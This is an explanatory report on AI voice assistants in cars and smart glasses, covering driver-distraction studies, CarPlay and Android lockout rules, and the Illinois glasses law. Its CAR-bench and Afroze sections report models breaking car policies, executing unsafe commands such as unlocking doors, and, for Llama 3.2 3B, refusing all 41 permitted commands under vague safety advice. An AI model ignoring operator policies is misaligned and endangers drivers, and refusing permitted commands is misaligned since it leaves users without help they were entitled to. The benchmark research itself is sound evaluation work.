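Drivers missed more than a quarter of the signals while only following a map, a high miss rate that makes the results harder to interpret. An unfamiliar route without spoken directions may have kept them busy, or the car's own vibration may have hidden the signal. If the baseline drive was already demanding, the study understates how much Gemini adds to the demands of ordinary driving. The study included no drive without route guidance, which could have tested this.

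Test conditions also differed from everyday use in ways that could overstate or understate the distraction. The drivers had to talk when the experimenter asked them to, but in their own cars they could wait for a quiet stretch of road. On the other hand, the route was easy. When a student driver stopped abruptly in front of one participant, the experimenter also paused the task until the participant felt ready to go on, whereas an assistant that can't detect road conditions would have kept talking.

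The drivers also only chatted with Gemini, and none had it go through their inbox, correct a dictated message, or approve an order. The study is good evidence about asking an assistant questions on a quiet suburban road, but little evidence about the email request from the start of this report.

### ChatGPT in a driving simulator

In an experiment at Virginia Tech, drivers were steadier with an AI assistant than without one. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, put 40 people with an average age of 24 in a simulator that moves with the virtual car. Each person drove for about 15 minutes under each of three conditions: no assistant, one that only played scripted remarks, and a ChatGPT-based assistant called CARA that could hold a conversation.

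Every drive included four unpleasant events, such as a child running into the road or a car cutting in. After each event, both assistants offered the same sympathetic remark, which a human operator triggered. Otherwise CARA stayed silent until the driver called it by name.

With CARA, the drivers accelerated and braked more evenly and varied less in their lane position. Their lane deviation measured 0.21 with CARA and 0.25 in both other conditions. Of the 39 drivers whose first choice could be counted, 25 preferred CARA.

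Steadier driving isn't necessarily safer, however. Mentally busy drivers often keep to their lane more closely than usual, possibly because they concentrate on steering at the expense of other things. Bond and colleagues didn't measure reaction times or use a detection response task, so their study doesn't establish whether such drivers would react in time to a child in the road.

The drivers also didn't talk much. Apart from replies to the sympathetic remarks and the exchanges that followed, the researchers recorded 251 questions and comments, or about six per driver in 15 minutes. A few drivers never spoke to CARA. The experiment therefore tested having an optional assistant available more than sustained conversation. This is closer to how people would use one in their own cars, but it makes the results a poor guide to what happens while a driver is talking.

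CARA failed to handle about 35% of requests adequately, partly because of speech recognition errors and a patchy internet connection. Some of the requests would have been risky to answer at all. One driver asked whether it was all right to overtake the vehicle ahead, though CARA had no view of the road. A lockout based only on word count or duration would miss this kind of danger, because even an answer as short as "yes, go ahead" could be unsafe.

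### Does a more natural voice help?

Assistants built on language models sound much more like people than older voice controls, which could make them easier to follow or more absorbing. Dittrich, Ko and Rieger tested the effect in a 2025 experiment, *Impact of voice assistants' conversational style on cognitive driver distraction*. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, cites it as evidence that conversational style affects cognitive distraction and that natural conversation is not necessarily safe.

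A stiff manner isn't a reliable solution either. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people in a simulator heard spoken reminders in various styles and pitches. The style the researchers called "frozen", combined with an alto voice, caused more stress and a higher mental load, which drivers reported in a questionnaire. The reminders were one-way, so the result may not apply to conversations.

Sound quality may have only a limited effect on distraction. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016) report that in their earlier experiments, it made no consistent difference whether a human or a computer voice read messages to the driver, but what the driver had to do with the messages mattered much more.

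### The laboratory evidence

Strayer's group at the University of Utah has produced much of the evidence that speech distracts drivers. The group rates tasks on a five-point scale, where 1 is driving with no other task and 5 is driving while doing the kind of memory task that Exponent later used. The ratings combine results from the laboratory, a simulator and a real car.

Listening to the radio or an audiobook was not very distracting. Talking on the phone rated about 2, whether or not the phone was hands-free, and so did listening to messages without answering them. When drivers also composed replies, the rating rose to 3, even though the system never misheard them. (An experimenter was secretly typing in what they said.)

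Using the real Siri of 2014 to handle texts, social media and calendar appointments rated above 4, although the drivers never touched or looked at the phone. Two crashes occurred in the simulator while drivers were using Siri. Strayer and colleagues attributed much of the difference to errors. Siri gave different responses to seemingly identical commands, and drivers had to start again to fix a badly dictated message.

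Their 2016 study tested whether practice would help. They had 257 people aged 21 to 70 try the voice controls in one of ten new cars, take the car home for five days to practise, and then repeat the test. The tasks were simple, such as calling a contact or tuning the radio. The average workload rating was 3.34, with a range from 2.37 to 4.57. Older drivers found the systems considerably harder than younger ones did, and tasks that were difficult on the first day were still relatively difficult after practice. The load also persisted for a while after the task ended.

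Today's assistants understand speech far better than Siri did in 2014, so the ratings above 4 are probably out of date for simple requests. The increase from 2 to 3 is more likely to still hold, because it appeared even with perfect speech recognition, and composing a reply takes thought however good the software is. Assistants also still make errors, as CARA's failure rate shows.

On the Utah scale, a phone call was only about a quarter of the way from plain driving to the memory task. In the Gemini study, judging by missed signals, the call and the multi-turn conversations were about 60% of the way from route guidance to the memory task, and single-turn Gemini was about two thirds of the way. The two studies used different measures and baselines, so these positions aren't strictly comparable, but talking to Gemini may be more demanding than "about the same as a phone call" suggests.

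### The evidence from ordinary driving

Naturalistic driving studies suggest the opposite. In these studies, researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' vehicles, record months of ordinary driving, and check whether activities such as talking on the phone were more common just before crashes and near-crashes than at other times.

Monk and colleagues list seven analyses from 2006 to 2024 in which conversation, on the phone or with a passenger, was not associated with a higher risk of crashes or near-crashes. In the same kind of research, looking at a device or operating it by hand clearly raised the risk. They therefore describe hands-free calls as a low-risk benchmark.

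They don't dispute the laboratory findings. A 2018 review by Caird and colleagues, which they cite, combined many experiments and found that talking slows drivers' reactions to hazards moderately. The usual explanation for the discrepancy is that drivers adapt by slowing down, leaving more room in front, or pausing the conversation when the traffic gets difficult. Most experiments prevent at least some of this by telling people when to talk and how fast to drive.

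Another explanation is that the detection response task exaggerates the danger. Mentally loaded drivers are slower to press a switch, but in some experiments they braked just as quickly as other drivers when the car ahead unexpectedly slowed. Braking for something that suddenly looms ahead may be close to automatic, whereas pressing a switch when a device buzzes on the collarbone is an artificial skill that drivers have only just learned. On this view, conversation mainly affects the parts of driving that need deliberate thought, such as navigating an unfamiliar junction.

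Conversation may also have benefits that partly offset the distraction it causes. *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (European Transport Safety Council, 2025) describes simulated late-night drives in which answering an assistant's questions helped keep sleepy drivers alert.

The naturalistic evidence may understate the risk of talking while driving. Crashes are rare, so even a large study may contain too few to reveal a modest increase in risk. Including near-crashes gives researchers more data, but near-crashes may not have the same causes as crashes. Drivers also choose when to talk. If they mostly do so on easy roads, conversation can look harmless on average and still be dangerous at a busy junction. Strayer and colleagues found that mental load lingers after drivers use voice controls. If it also lingers after a conversation, a researcher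 who checks only the last few seconds before a crash could count a distracted driver as undistracted.

These are good reasons not to treat the risk as zero. According to a project report from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, cognitive distraction affects some driving behaviour, but it is unclear how much it increases the risk of a crash. Still, if hands-free talk were nearly as dangerous as texting, the naturalistic studies should have shown it by now. Those studies deserve more weight in deciding whether to lock speech altogether, because they count crashes and near-crashes in real traffic. The laboratory work is more useful for deciding which spoken tasks to limit, because it can compare them under the same conditions.

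The evidence on phone calls may not apply to AI assistants. An assistant is always available, so drivers may talk to it for longer than they would talk to a person on the phone. If conversation carries a risk per minute too small for the phone studies to detect, that risk would matter more once drivers talk for an hour a day instead of ten minutes.

A passenger can also help by adapting the conversation to the driving, which an assistant currently can't do. In a simulator experiment by Drews and colleagues (2008, cited by Bond and colleagues), drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone, because passengers paused or changed the subject when the driving got harder. Caird's review found no such advantage on average. If passengers do have this advantage, a car could give its assistant a similar one by silencing it during hard braking or at a complicated junction.

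### Locking speech, text and pictures

The evidence is much stronger for locking text and pictures than for locking speech. Reading and tapping take the driver's eyes off the road, and naturalistic studies link this to crashes. Replacing a screen with speech usually helps, though not in every respect. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes a test of a 2013 Chevrolet and a 2013 Volvo in which drivers looked away less often and more briefly when they used voice control, but reported a higher workload.

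A blanket lock on speech would be hard to justify on current evidence. It would block short spoken answers that are probably no riskier than a remark on the phone, and some drivers might look up the answer by hand instead. But not all speech is harmless, and the Utah experiments suggest that lockouts should depend on how much the driver has to do. Listening to an answer takes fairly little effort, composing a message takes more, and correcting a message the assistant got wrong takes more still.

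This supports letting the driver with new emails to answer hear short summaries and dictate brief replies, but with a limit on corrections. If a reply needs a second correction, the assistant could save it as a draft until the car is in Park. The driver should also be able to start and stop the assistant by voice, because a mainly spoken task becomes partly visual if it begins with two taps on a screen.

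## How do cars and phone-in-car systems limit assistants today?

Apple and Google both restrict what an assistant can put on the car's screen, and Apple also restricts which other software a third-party chatbot can use. Neither does much to limit the conversation itself. Drivers can therefore hear summaries of new emails on both systems, though not from every assistant.

### Outside chatbots in CarPlay

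Until spring 2026, Siri was the only assistant in CarPlay. Apple's iOS 26.4 update opened CarPlay to other companies' chatbots, and ChatGPT arrived at the start of April. Each chatbot needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to one app at a time after reviewing the request, according to AppleInsider. T3's *Apple CarPlay update could make your car a lot more chatty* reports that most other CarPlay apps have to send all speech through Siri's software.

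Apple sets the rules for these apps in its developer guide. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (2026) and AppleInsider describe most of the main ones:

- Voice must be the main way to use the app, and the app shouldn't answer with text or pictures.
- While a conversation is active, the app must show Apple's voice control screen, which has room for up to four buttons.
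- The app may have no more than three screens, including the first.
- The app can't have its own wake word, and it can't control the car or the iPhone.

Apple can enforce the ban on written answers by refusing an entitlement. The voice control screen also leaves little room for them, because it is a template, a ready-made layout that CarPlay draws and the app only fills in. Before the launch, iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* reported that chatbots would also be able to show a list of nearby places with a small map. ChatGPT can make little use of this because it can't access maps or live location, according to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*.

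Apple requires chatbots to open directly into a voice conversation, according to AppleInsider, but ChatGPT opens to a list of chats unless the user changes a setting on the iPhone. By default, a driver selects ChatGPT on the car's screen, then "New voice chat", and waits for "Connecting" to change to "Listening" before talking. This takes two taps, the same number as starting Gemini Live took in the on-road study by Monk and colleagues. With Microsoft's Copilot, the driver can say "Hey, Siri, ask Copilot" instead of making the second tap.

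The two apps handle the email request differently. ChatGPT in CarPlay can't affect other apps such as Mail. Microsoft says Copilot can help a driver catch up on emails and messages, presumably because it reads the mailbox through the user's online account rather than the iPhone's mail app. If so, Apple's ban on controlling the phone has a large gap, since it doesn't cover the services that a chatbot connects to over the internet.

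OpenAI and Microsoft both leave the final judgement about safety to the driver. OpenAI tells users to "avoid interacting with your device while the vehicle is in motion", and Microsoft gives almost the same advice. Yet both companies promote the feature for use while driving, and their instructions involve tapping the car's screen. Neither company describes a lock that would enforce this advice.

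Apple gives its own assistant more freedom. Siri could already make calls and send messages from CarPlay, and *4 New CarPlay Features & Enhancements Coming With iOS 27* (Srinivas, 2026) listed a new version called Siri AI among the additions. Apple released iOS 27 in September. A month later, AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026) described how its writer had gone from using CarPlay only for podcasts and navigation to using the phone for more things at the wheel. This is one person's experience, but other drivers will probably do the same as assistants become more useful.

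### Parked, idling and moving in Android

Besides Android Auto, Google makes Android Automotive, an operating system that carmakers install in the car itself. They can also include Google's own apps, an option Google calls "Google built-in".

The lockout rules for Android Automotive are public and fairly precise. The system works out a driving state from the car's gear and speed, and Android Open Source Project's *Car User Experience Restrictions* gives the default restrictions for each state:

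- **Parked.** The car is in Park, and nothing is restricted.
- **Idling.** The car is stationary but not in Park. The system blocks video and set-up screens.
- **Moving.** The car is moving and not in Park. All restrictions apply.

At a red light, these defaults are more lenient than NHTSA's guidelines, because they don't block the keyboard while the car is idling.

Carmakers can change the rules, for example to suit local standards in Europe or Japan. They can also limit the length of text, the number of items a driver can browse, and the number of menu layers in an app. New rules take effect only after the system restarts with the car in Park, so the rules can't change during a drive. Carmakers can add modes too, such as one for passengers or one for teenagers. Additional screens have no restrictions by default, so if the driver can see the front passenger's screen, the carmaker has to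 add a rule to stop video from playing there.

If the system can't read its saved rules, it applies full restrictions whenever the car isn't in Park. But until it receives data about the car's gear and speed, for instance during startup, it treats the car as parked, so someone who drives off quickly could go unrestricted for a moment.

### How an app qualifies for use while driving

When a car is not in Park, Android Automotive runs only the parts of an app that the developer has labelled "distraction optimized". Developers can therefore offer one set of screens for a parked car and a simpler set for a moving one.

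However, the label is only a declaration. According to Android Open Source Project's *Driver Distraction Guidelines*, Android "can't detect or enforce an app's actual adherence to the restrictions". Google's reviewers are supposed to check adherence when a developer submits the app to Google Play. The app also has to enforce some restrictions itself. In the sample code in Android Open Source Project's *Consume car driving state and UX restrictions*, Android notifies the app that video is not allowed, and the app has to stop its own video.

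This arrangement suits a music player, because a reviewer can look at every type of screen it has, but a reviewer can only sample an AI assistant's answers. An assistant could pass the review and later fill a labelled screen with a long recipe, unless the carmaker has set a limit on text and the app follows it.

Google also controls which kinds of app may appear in Android Auto. In April 2026, it did not allow third-party chatbots, according to Android Authority's *Android Auto left behind as ChatGPT comes to CarPlay*. The ban applied even in a parked car, where people could watch videos and play games, so it is hard to see a safety reason for it. At the end of November, Android Auto still had no ChatGPT app, though drivers could reach ChatGPT through the phone's hands-free function, as MovilZona's *ChatGPT en Android Auto* (2026) explains.

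Google may be preparing to allow assistant apps in Android for Cars. In *What's new in Android for Cars*, Kleinert, Gefen and Weathers (2026) announced that developers would get templates for conversations. They also promised that an app could use a template while the car is moving and switch to its full design in Park.

### What Gemini can do in the car

Google's ban on chatbots in Android Auto doesn't apply to its own assistant, Gemini. Besides the inbox summaries described earlier, a driver can ask Gemini to find a hotel's address in an email and navigate there, check a calendar, or take notes. In a picture Kim used to introduce these features, the driver's spoken request appears as text on the dashboard beside the map. This gives the driver something to read, though it isn't a written answer of the kind Apple bans.

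Gemini has replaced Google Assistant in cars with Google built-in, starting with Volvo (Gizmodo). In these cars, it can also answer questions about the car, such as what a warning light means or whether a new television will fit in the boot (Neowin).

The restrictions in Android's published examples all concern what a driver sees or touches, such as video, the keyboard and the length of text. None of them would stop Gemini from reading aloud a summary of 40 emails.

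### Driving modes on phones

A phone that isn't connected to the car's screen needs its own restrictions. The iPhone has Driving Focus, which silences notifications and can automatically reply that the user is driving. Users can turn it on by hand or set it to start when the phone connects to a car or detects that it is in one. Drivers as well as passengers can turn it off by telling the phone "I'm not driving".

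Driving Focus mainly reduces interruptions. It can silence the alert for a new email, but it isn't designed to stop the driver from asking an assistant what the email says, so it restricts assistants much less than a lockout would.

### Carmakers' own assistants

A carmaker's assistant can do more than a phone app, because the carmaker can connect it to the windows, lights and heating. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their assistants, and that BMW has announced language-model features for its own. Tesla put Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into its cars in July 2025. At first Grok could only hold conversations, but an update that December let it set and change navigation destinations.

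Carmakers have published less about how they restrict these assistants than Google has about Android. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), two of whom work at BMW, write that in production cars, a rule-based safety layer would typically double-check any safety-critical action an assistant attempts.

The table compares the three main systems while the car is moving.

| Function | CarPlay | Android Auto | Android Automotive, default rules |
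|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an assistant | Siri and chatbots that Apple has approved | Gemini, but no outside chatbot apps | Allowed, with Gemini in cars that have Google built-in |
| Written or picture answers | Not allowed for outside chatbots | Gemini shows the driver's request as text | Only on labelled screens, and the carmaker can limit text length |
| Hearing emails | Copilot can help, ChatGPT can't use the Mail app | Gemini summarises and searches Gmail | Depends on the assistant |
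| Sending a message | Siri can, ChatGPT can't use messaging apps | Gemini can, by voice | Depends on the assistant |
| Video | Blocked | Sound only, in apps that allow it | Blocked |

### Locking the function or instructing the model

A lock is more dependable than an instruction to the model because users can sometimes get past an instruction by insisting. The model may also stop following its instructions in a long conversation, whereas the code behind a lock checks the gear and gives the same result every time. But if the car mistakes a passenger for the driver, the code will repeat that mistake on every trip.

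Only the model can adapt what it says. A platform could cut off the sound after ten seconds, but that might be mid-sentence. A model can pick out the one email that matters and summarise it in ten seconds, or suggest leaving a message about a job offer until the car is parked because it needs a careful reply. These judgements are too varied to write down as fixed rules, and they are largely up to the assistant's maker. OpenAI describes conversations in CarPlay as similar to those in its iPhone app, and it doesn't list shorter answers among the differences.

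A sensible design would therefore handle the email request with both methods. The platform would control the screen and the sending, and the model would keep its summaries short.

### Do models obey a car's rules?

Kirmayr and colleagues built CAR-bench to test how reliably models follow instructions in a simulated car, with a second language model playing the driver. The model being tested has 58 tools, for tasks such as opening windows, planning routes and sending emails, and must follow 19 policies. One policy requires it to get the driver's confirmation before sending an email. Another requires it to check the weather before opening the sunroof, and to ask for confirmation if the weather isn't fine.

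The 240 tasks come in three types. In 100 ordinary tasks, the model has to reach the right result without breaking a policy. In another 90, the researchers removed something the model needs, and it has to admit that it can't help. The remaining 50 contain an ambiguity that the model has to resolve by looking up information or asking the driver.

Each model tries every task three times, and a task counts as solved only if all three attempts succeed. By this measure, GPT-5 scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%, averaged over the three task types. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% but all three times on only 36%. For example, it checked the weather before opening the sunroof on some attempts but not on others.

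Most of these failures weren't direct policy violations. On a single attempt at the ordinary tasks, GPT-5 broke a policy about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for the older GPT-4.1. It much more often acted before gathering enough information. CAR-bench later reported 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models are improving, but a lockout that failed even 4% of the time would be poor.

### What happens when code enforces the rules

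A July 2026 competition based on CAR-bench allows some comparison between the two methods. The organisers tested the entries on 30 hidden tasks, again with three attempts at each.

*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) moved every policy that code could check into the tools. If the model tried to switch on the high beams while the fog lights were on, the tool would apply the rule even if the model failed to follow it. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, this system solved 60% of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' baseline on the same model. Matveev also changed the system so that the model used its tools by writing short programs, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the enforced policies.

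The comparison with the runner-up is more informative. Both systems used the same model, and each succeeded on 57 of 90 attempts. But Matveev's system solved 18 tasks all three times, while the runner-up did so on 15. This fits the idea that code makes behaviour more consistent, though a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

Good instructions can also improve an assistant's performance a lot. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare successful and failed attempts and turn the lessons into written guidance, then gave the assistant the parts that suited each conversation. On the public tasks, the guidance raised GPT-5.5's score from 59.9% to 94.5%, but Wu and colleagues had developed it on those same tasks, so the hidden ones are a fairer test. Using the stronger model GPT-5.6-Sol, their system won the competition's open track with 70%. It failed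 at least one attempt on nine of the 30 hidden tasks.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 drafts each action and code checks the draft before it is executed. For example, a policy might require closing any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the code determines that both must close and sends the draft back with the missing commands.

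This system scored 53.3%, one task better than the organisers' baseline of 50%. It did best when the code could look up a fact, such as whether a tool existed, and worst on ambiguous requests. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and the driver said yes, but it can't determine whether the question was needed. The checking was also slow. Each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, and a driver who hears nothing for that long may well look at the screen to see what's wrong. Enforcing rules in code doesn't have to be slow, since Matveev's system needed only about three seconds for a typical task.

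### Commands that depend on the situation

Afroze and colleagues ran a test closer to a lockout decision, giving five models 202 written scenarios, each with a command, the speaker's role, the state of the car, and the functions available. For example, "Unlock all doors" may be fine in Park but not at motorway speed. For each scenario, the model chose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation, or leaving the driver to do it by hand.

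The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, matched the researchers' answer in 89.1% of scenarios, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, in 40.1%. The three strongest models each carried out the command immediately in two or three of the 161 scenarios where they should not have, even though the researchers had given them accurate information about the speaker and the car. A real assistant may not have that information.

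Llama 3.2 3B's behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers worded its instructions. With general advice about vehicle safety, it refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out. With detailed rules, it refused only 17 of them, but it wrongly carried out six of the 161 other commands, up from none. A stronger model would probably cope better with vague advice, but a developer can't assume that "be careful while the user is driving" will produce sensible behaviour.

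Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer should check permissions and the state of the car before any function runs. Their results support this for commands such as unlocking doors, where one mistake can be serious. The results are less useful on distraction, because neither their test nor CAR-bench measures whether an assistant talks too long or picks a bad moment to ask the driver a question.

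## What do smart glasses and other wearables do when the wearer is driving?

The Meta Ray-Ban Display has an optional setting that turns off the screen at high speed and leaves only sound, but wearers can turn the screen back on with a double tap. Since July 2026, Illinois has banned drivers from using AI glasses on the road, even by voice, with few exceptions.

### Driving detection, step by step

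A help page from Meta explains how the setting, called driving detection, works:

1. The wearer turns on "Driving detection assistance" in the Meta AI app on a phone, and gives the app permission to use the phone's motion data.
2. While the wearer has the glasses on, the phone checks for high-speed movement. Without a paired phone, the feature does nothing.
3. When the phone registers high speed, the glasses switch to a mode called audio only. Notifications no longer light up the display, and the Meta AI assistant answers only by voice.
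4. The wearer can still wake the display by double-tapping the touchpad on the glasses with two fingers. Wearers of the Neural Band, a wristband that senses hand gestures, can double-tap middle finger and thumb instead. Either way, the display then works as usual.
5. The restriction ends when the phone no longer registers high speed, or when the wearer says "Hey Meta, I'm a passenger" or "Hey Meta, I'm not driving".

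Someone who turns on the feature but has denied the app access to motion data may think it is working when it isn't.

Like the safety guide, the help page gives no speed threshold. It warns that some phones detect high-speed movement faster than others, but doesn't explain what happens at a red light. If the phone stops registering high speed while the car waits, a message could appear on the display just before the light turns green.

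### Why this is not a lockout

The help page says that driving detection will "prevent your display from turning on", but also that "you can always manually wake your display". Both statements are true only if the first means that the display won't turn on by itself. Driving detection therefore stops the glasses from interrupting the driver, who can still wake the display and look at anything on it.

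If a message arrives while the wearer is driving at 65 mph, the display stays dark, which is better than showing the text unasked. But the wearer can still read the message by tapping finger and thumb together, hardly moving the hand from the wheel. The feature can detect driving and has a rule for what to do, but it cannot enforce that rule against the wearer, and more accurate detection wouldn't change this.

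It is even weaker than a lockout that a passenger declaration lifts, because the driver doesn't have to lie to wake the display.

The display may also wake by accident. Meta warns in its safety guide that hand gestures made during other activities, or a bump against the frame, can turn on the display, start music or activate the assistant. Steering involves plenty of hand movement. Audio only still lets the wearer wake the display by gesture, so it presumably doesn't prevent accidental activation.

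Meta could turn the feature into a lockout with a fairly small change, by making the glasses ignore both wake gestures at high speed until the wearer says they are a passenger. Drivers could still lie, but they could no longer wake the display by habit or by mistake, and passengers would only have to say one sentence.

Even then, the lockout would cover only the screen. Restricting the assistant to audio would not limit how long it talks or what it does for the driver.

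### Cycling, walking and machinery

Driving detection responds only to speed, so it does little for wearers who are in danger at low speed. They have to turn on audio-only mode themselves. Meta's safety guide advises precautions around uneven ground, stairs, traffic and hazardous materials. It also warns that images on the display can block the wearer's view, especially at night or in rain or fog.

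If the wearer can't remove the hazard, Meta suggests five precautions: take the glasses off, turn off their electronics, keep the volume low enough to stay aware of the surroundings, use audio only, or turn on driving detection. Because the list uses "or", a cyclist could follow the advice by turning down the volume and leaving the display on. Taking the glasses off doesn't help someone who needs their prescription lenses to see the road.

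The guide doesn't forbid using the display while driving or cycling, and it makes the wearer responsible for obeying local law.

A lockout for walking would be hard to design, because locking the display whenever the wearer moves would disable the glasses' walking directions. Meta instead tells wearers to compare the directions with what they see around them and to follow posted signs.

Lockouts are even harder to apply to machinery, because speed is a poor indicator of danger. Someone using a circular saw hardly moves, and a forklift may go no faster than a jogger. An employer who wanted a lockout would need another signal, such as the glasses' location in the building or a link to the machine.

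### Other glasses and headsets

NHTSA has no final guideline for glasses, so each maker decides whether to include a driving mode. A mode that switches to sound would restrict glasses with displays but not audio-only ones. In June 2026, Android Authority contrasted Snap's newly launched Specs, which have displays, with forthcoming audio-only glasses from Google and Samsung.

Amazon is developing glasses with a display for its delivery drivers. Pero (2026), in *Illinois Could Become the First State to Ban Drivers From Wearing Smart Glasses*, says they put navigation in front of drivers' eyes "as they drive". However, when Amazon presented the glasses in October 2025, it said that they activate once the driver has parked. If the finished product works that way, it will be much closer to a lockout than Meta's feature. Amazon is well placed to build a lockout because it runs the delivery operation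 and can get data from the van showing whether it is parked.

Mixed-reality headsets cover the eyes and show virtual objects over a camera view of the surroundings. Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest headsets have a travel mode for passengers, for example on a plane. A vehicle's movement normally disrupts the headset's motion tracking and makes virtual windows drift. Travel mode corrects for this, so it is meant to make the headset more usable in a moving vehicle rather than to restrict its use.

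### Experiments with Google Glass

Google Glass, which first reached users in 2013, had a small screen just above the wearer's right eye. Its supporters argued that drivers could read a message on it without looking down, and researchers soon tested the idea.

Sawyer and colleagues (2014), in *Google Glass: A Driver Distraction Cause or Cure?*, put 40 young adults in a driving simulator and had them exchange messages using either Glass or a smartphone. While they were messaging, the car ahead braked hard. Messaging on either device made people drive worse. Glass users responded to the braking no better than phone users, though they returned to normal driving sooner afterwards. The researchers also saw signs that wearing Glass without using it might make driving slightly worse.

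A second simulator study, *Texting while driving using Google Glass* by He and colleagues (2015), had experienced drivers follow another car while they typed on a phone, dictated to a phone, or dictated to Glass. Typing was clearly the worst. When dictating to Glass, drivers left their lane less often and reported a lower workload than when dictating to the phone. But they drove worse with all three methods than when they weren't texting.

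Whether smart glasses make driving safer therefore depends on what the driver would have done without them. Using glasses is probably safer than typing on a phone, but it is more dangerous than leaving the message until the end of the trip. Drivers are also less likely to wait if the glasses show each message as it arrives.

These results are only a rough guide to today's products, because the drivers handled short messages in a simulator rather than open-ended conversations in traffic. An AI assistant can also display far more than a text message contains. The finding about merely wearing Glass was tentative and may have been due to the device's novelty.

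NHTSA's tests would also be hard to apply to glasses. In the simulator test, a driver could read a see-through display while facing straight ahead, so an eye tracker might record eyes on the road. In the occlusion test, the opaque goggles would leave the display visible, because it is closer to the eye than the goggles are. A fair test would have to check whether drivers notice things on the road, for instance with a detection response task.

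### What the Illinois law bans

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 31, 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to a local television report quoted in *It's now signed into law* (Miller, 2026). The part about glasses takes up a few lines of a long act that also covers vehicle registration, parking for people with disabilities, and tow trucks. *Bill expanding oversight of Illinois tow truck industry heads to governor* (Herald-Whig, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the act unanimously. The vote may reveal little about legislators' views on smart glasses, since they were voting on the whole package.

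Illinois already prohibited drivers from using an "electronic communication device", such as a phone or tablet, while operating a motor vehicle on a roadway. The new act, Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning transportation*, also known as Public Act 104-0682, makes three changes:

- It adds "artificial intelligence smart glasses" to the list of devices.
- It removes such glasses from the exemption for hands-free and voice-operated use.
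- It removes them from the exemption for drivers stuck in stopped traffic with the car in neutral or Park.

The definition still excludes any device that is "physically or electronically integrated into the motor vehicle". A driver can therefore ask Gemini a question through the dashboard, but might break the law by asking the same question through smart glasses. The table shows how the law treats a driver who wants an assistant to go through new emails.

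| How the driver reaches the assistant | Car moving | Stopped in traffic, in Park | Parked on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the dashboard | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phone, by voice | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Phone, by hand | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| AI glasses, by voice | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |

The strangest result is in the third column, where a driver in a traffic jam with the car in Park may type an email on a phone but may not dictate one to glasses.

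The maximum fine is $75 for a first offence, $100 for a second, $125 for a third, and $150 after that. A violation that causes a crash is a misdemeanor if someone else is seriously injured and a felony if someone else dies, and the fine in either case is at least $1,000.

### Exemptions and unclear terms

Drivers may still use AI glasses to report an emergency and stay in contact with emergency services. Police officers and first responders have exemptions for their work. The law applies only to motor vehicles, so cyclists don't need an exemption.

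Another exemption lets a driver press a single button to start or end a "voice communication". The legislature excluded AI glasses by name from two other exemptions, but not from this one. A driver could therefore argue that starting a phone call with one press on the frame is legal, even though starting it entirely by voice is not. It is unclear whether the exemption covers the call as well as the button press, or whether talking to an AI assistant counts as a voice communication.

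It is similarly unclear whether a driver may play music through smart glasses. The law exempts devices with several functions, and gives a music player as one example, as long as the purpose is "not otherwise prohibited", so the driver might qualify. But a court could reason that the legislature would be unlikely to have removed the hands-free exemption if such a broad one still applied.

The amended section doesn't define "artificial intelligence smart glasses" either. The definition matters because glasses without AI would keep the hands-free exemption, though they are probably still electronic communication devices. On a literal reading, Illinois treats glasses with an assistant and no screen more strictly than glasses with a screen and no assistant, which is backwards if the aim is to keep drivers' eyes on the road. A smartwatch would probably keep the exemption too, even if it runs the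 same assistant as the glasses.

### Using or wearing?

The Illinois law bans using AI glasses while driving, not wearing them. Press reports have often blurred this distinction. Pero's headline, for example, refers to wearing, and the article says anyone in a serious crash "while wearing smart glasses" could face criminal charges. Under the law, those charges require that the driver was using the glasses and that this use was a cause of the death or injury.

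The difference between wearing smart glasses and using them matters most to people with prescription lenses. On an ordinary reading, a driver who turns off the electronics is just wearing glasses. The law is less clear about a driver who leaves them on and ignores them. The section has no definition of "using" that would settle whether that driver is using the device when an unrequested notification arrives.

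New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1054* (2025) would extend the state's ban on hand-held devices to head-mounted ones. It would define "using" as holding or wearing a device while doing one of several things, such as viewing images or reading email. Under existing law, a driver who holds a device "in a conspicuous manner" is presumed to be using it and has to produce evidence to the contrary. The bill would extend this presumption to wearing a device, so it could apply to a driver wearing recognisable smart glasses even if they were switched off.

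### Bills in other places

New York legislators have been trying to pass this ban since the time of Google Glass. The New York State Senate's 2013 version cited the arrival of "glasses like devices" that could access the internet and film video. Senators introduced further versions in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the latest was still in committee in July 2026. A separate bill from April 2026, which LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09752* (2026) summarises, would prohibit using virtual reality headsets while driving. Unlike the Illinois law, it would also apply to cyclists.

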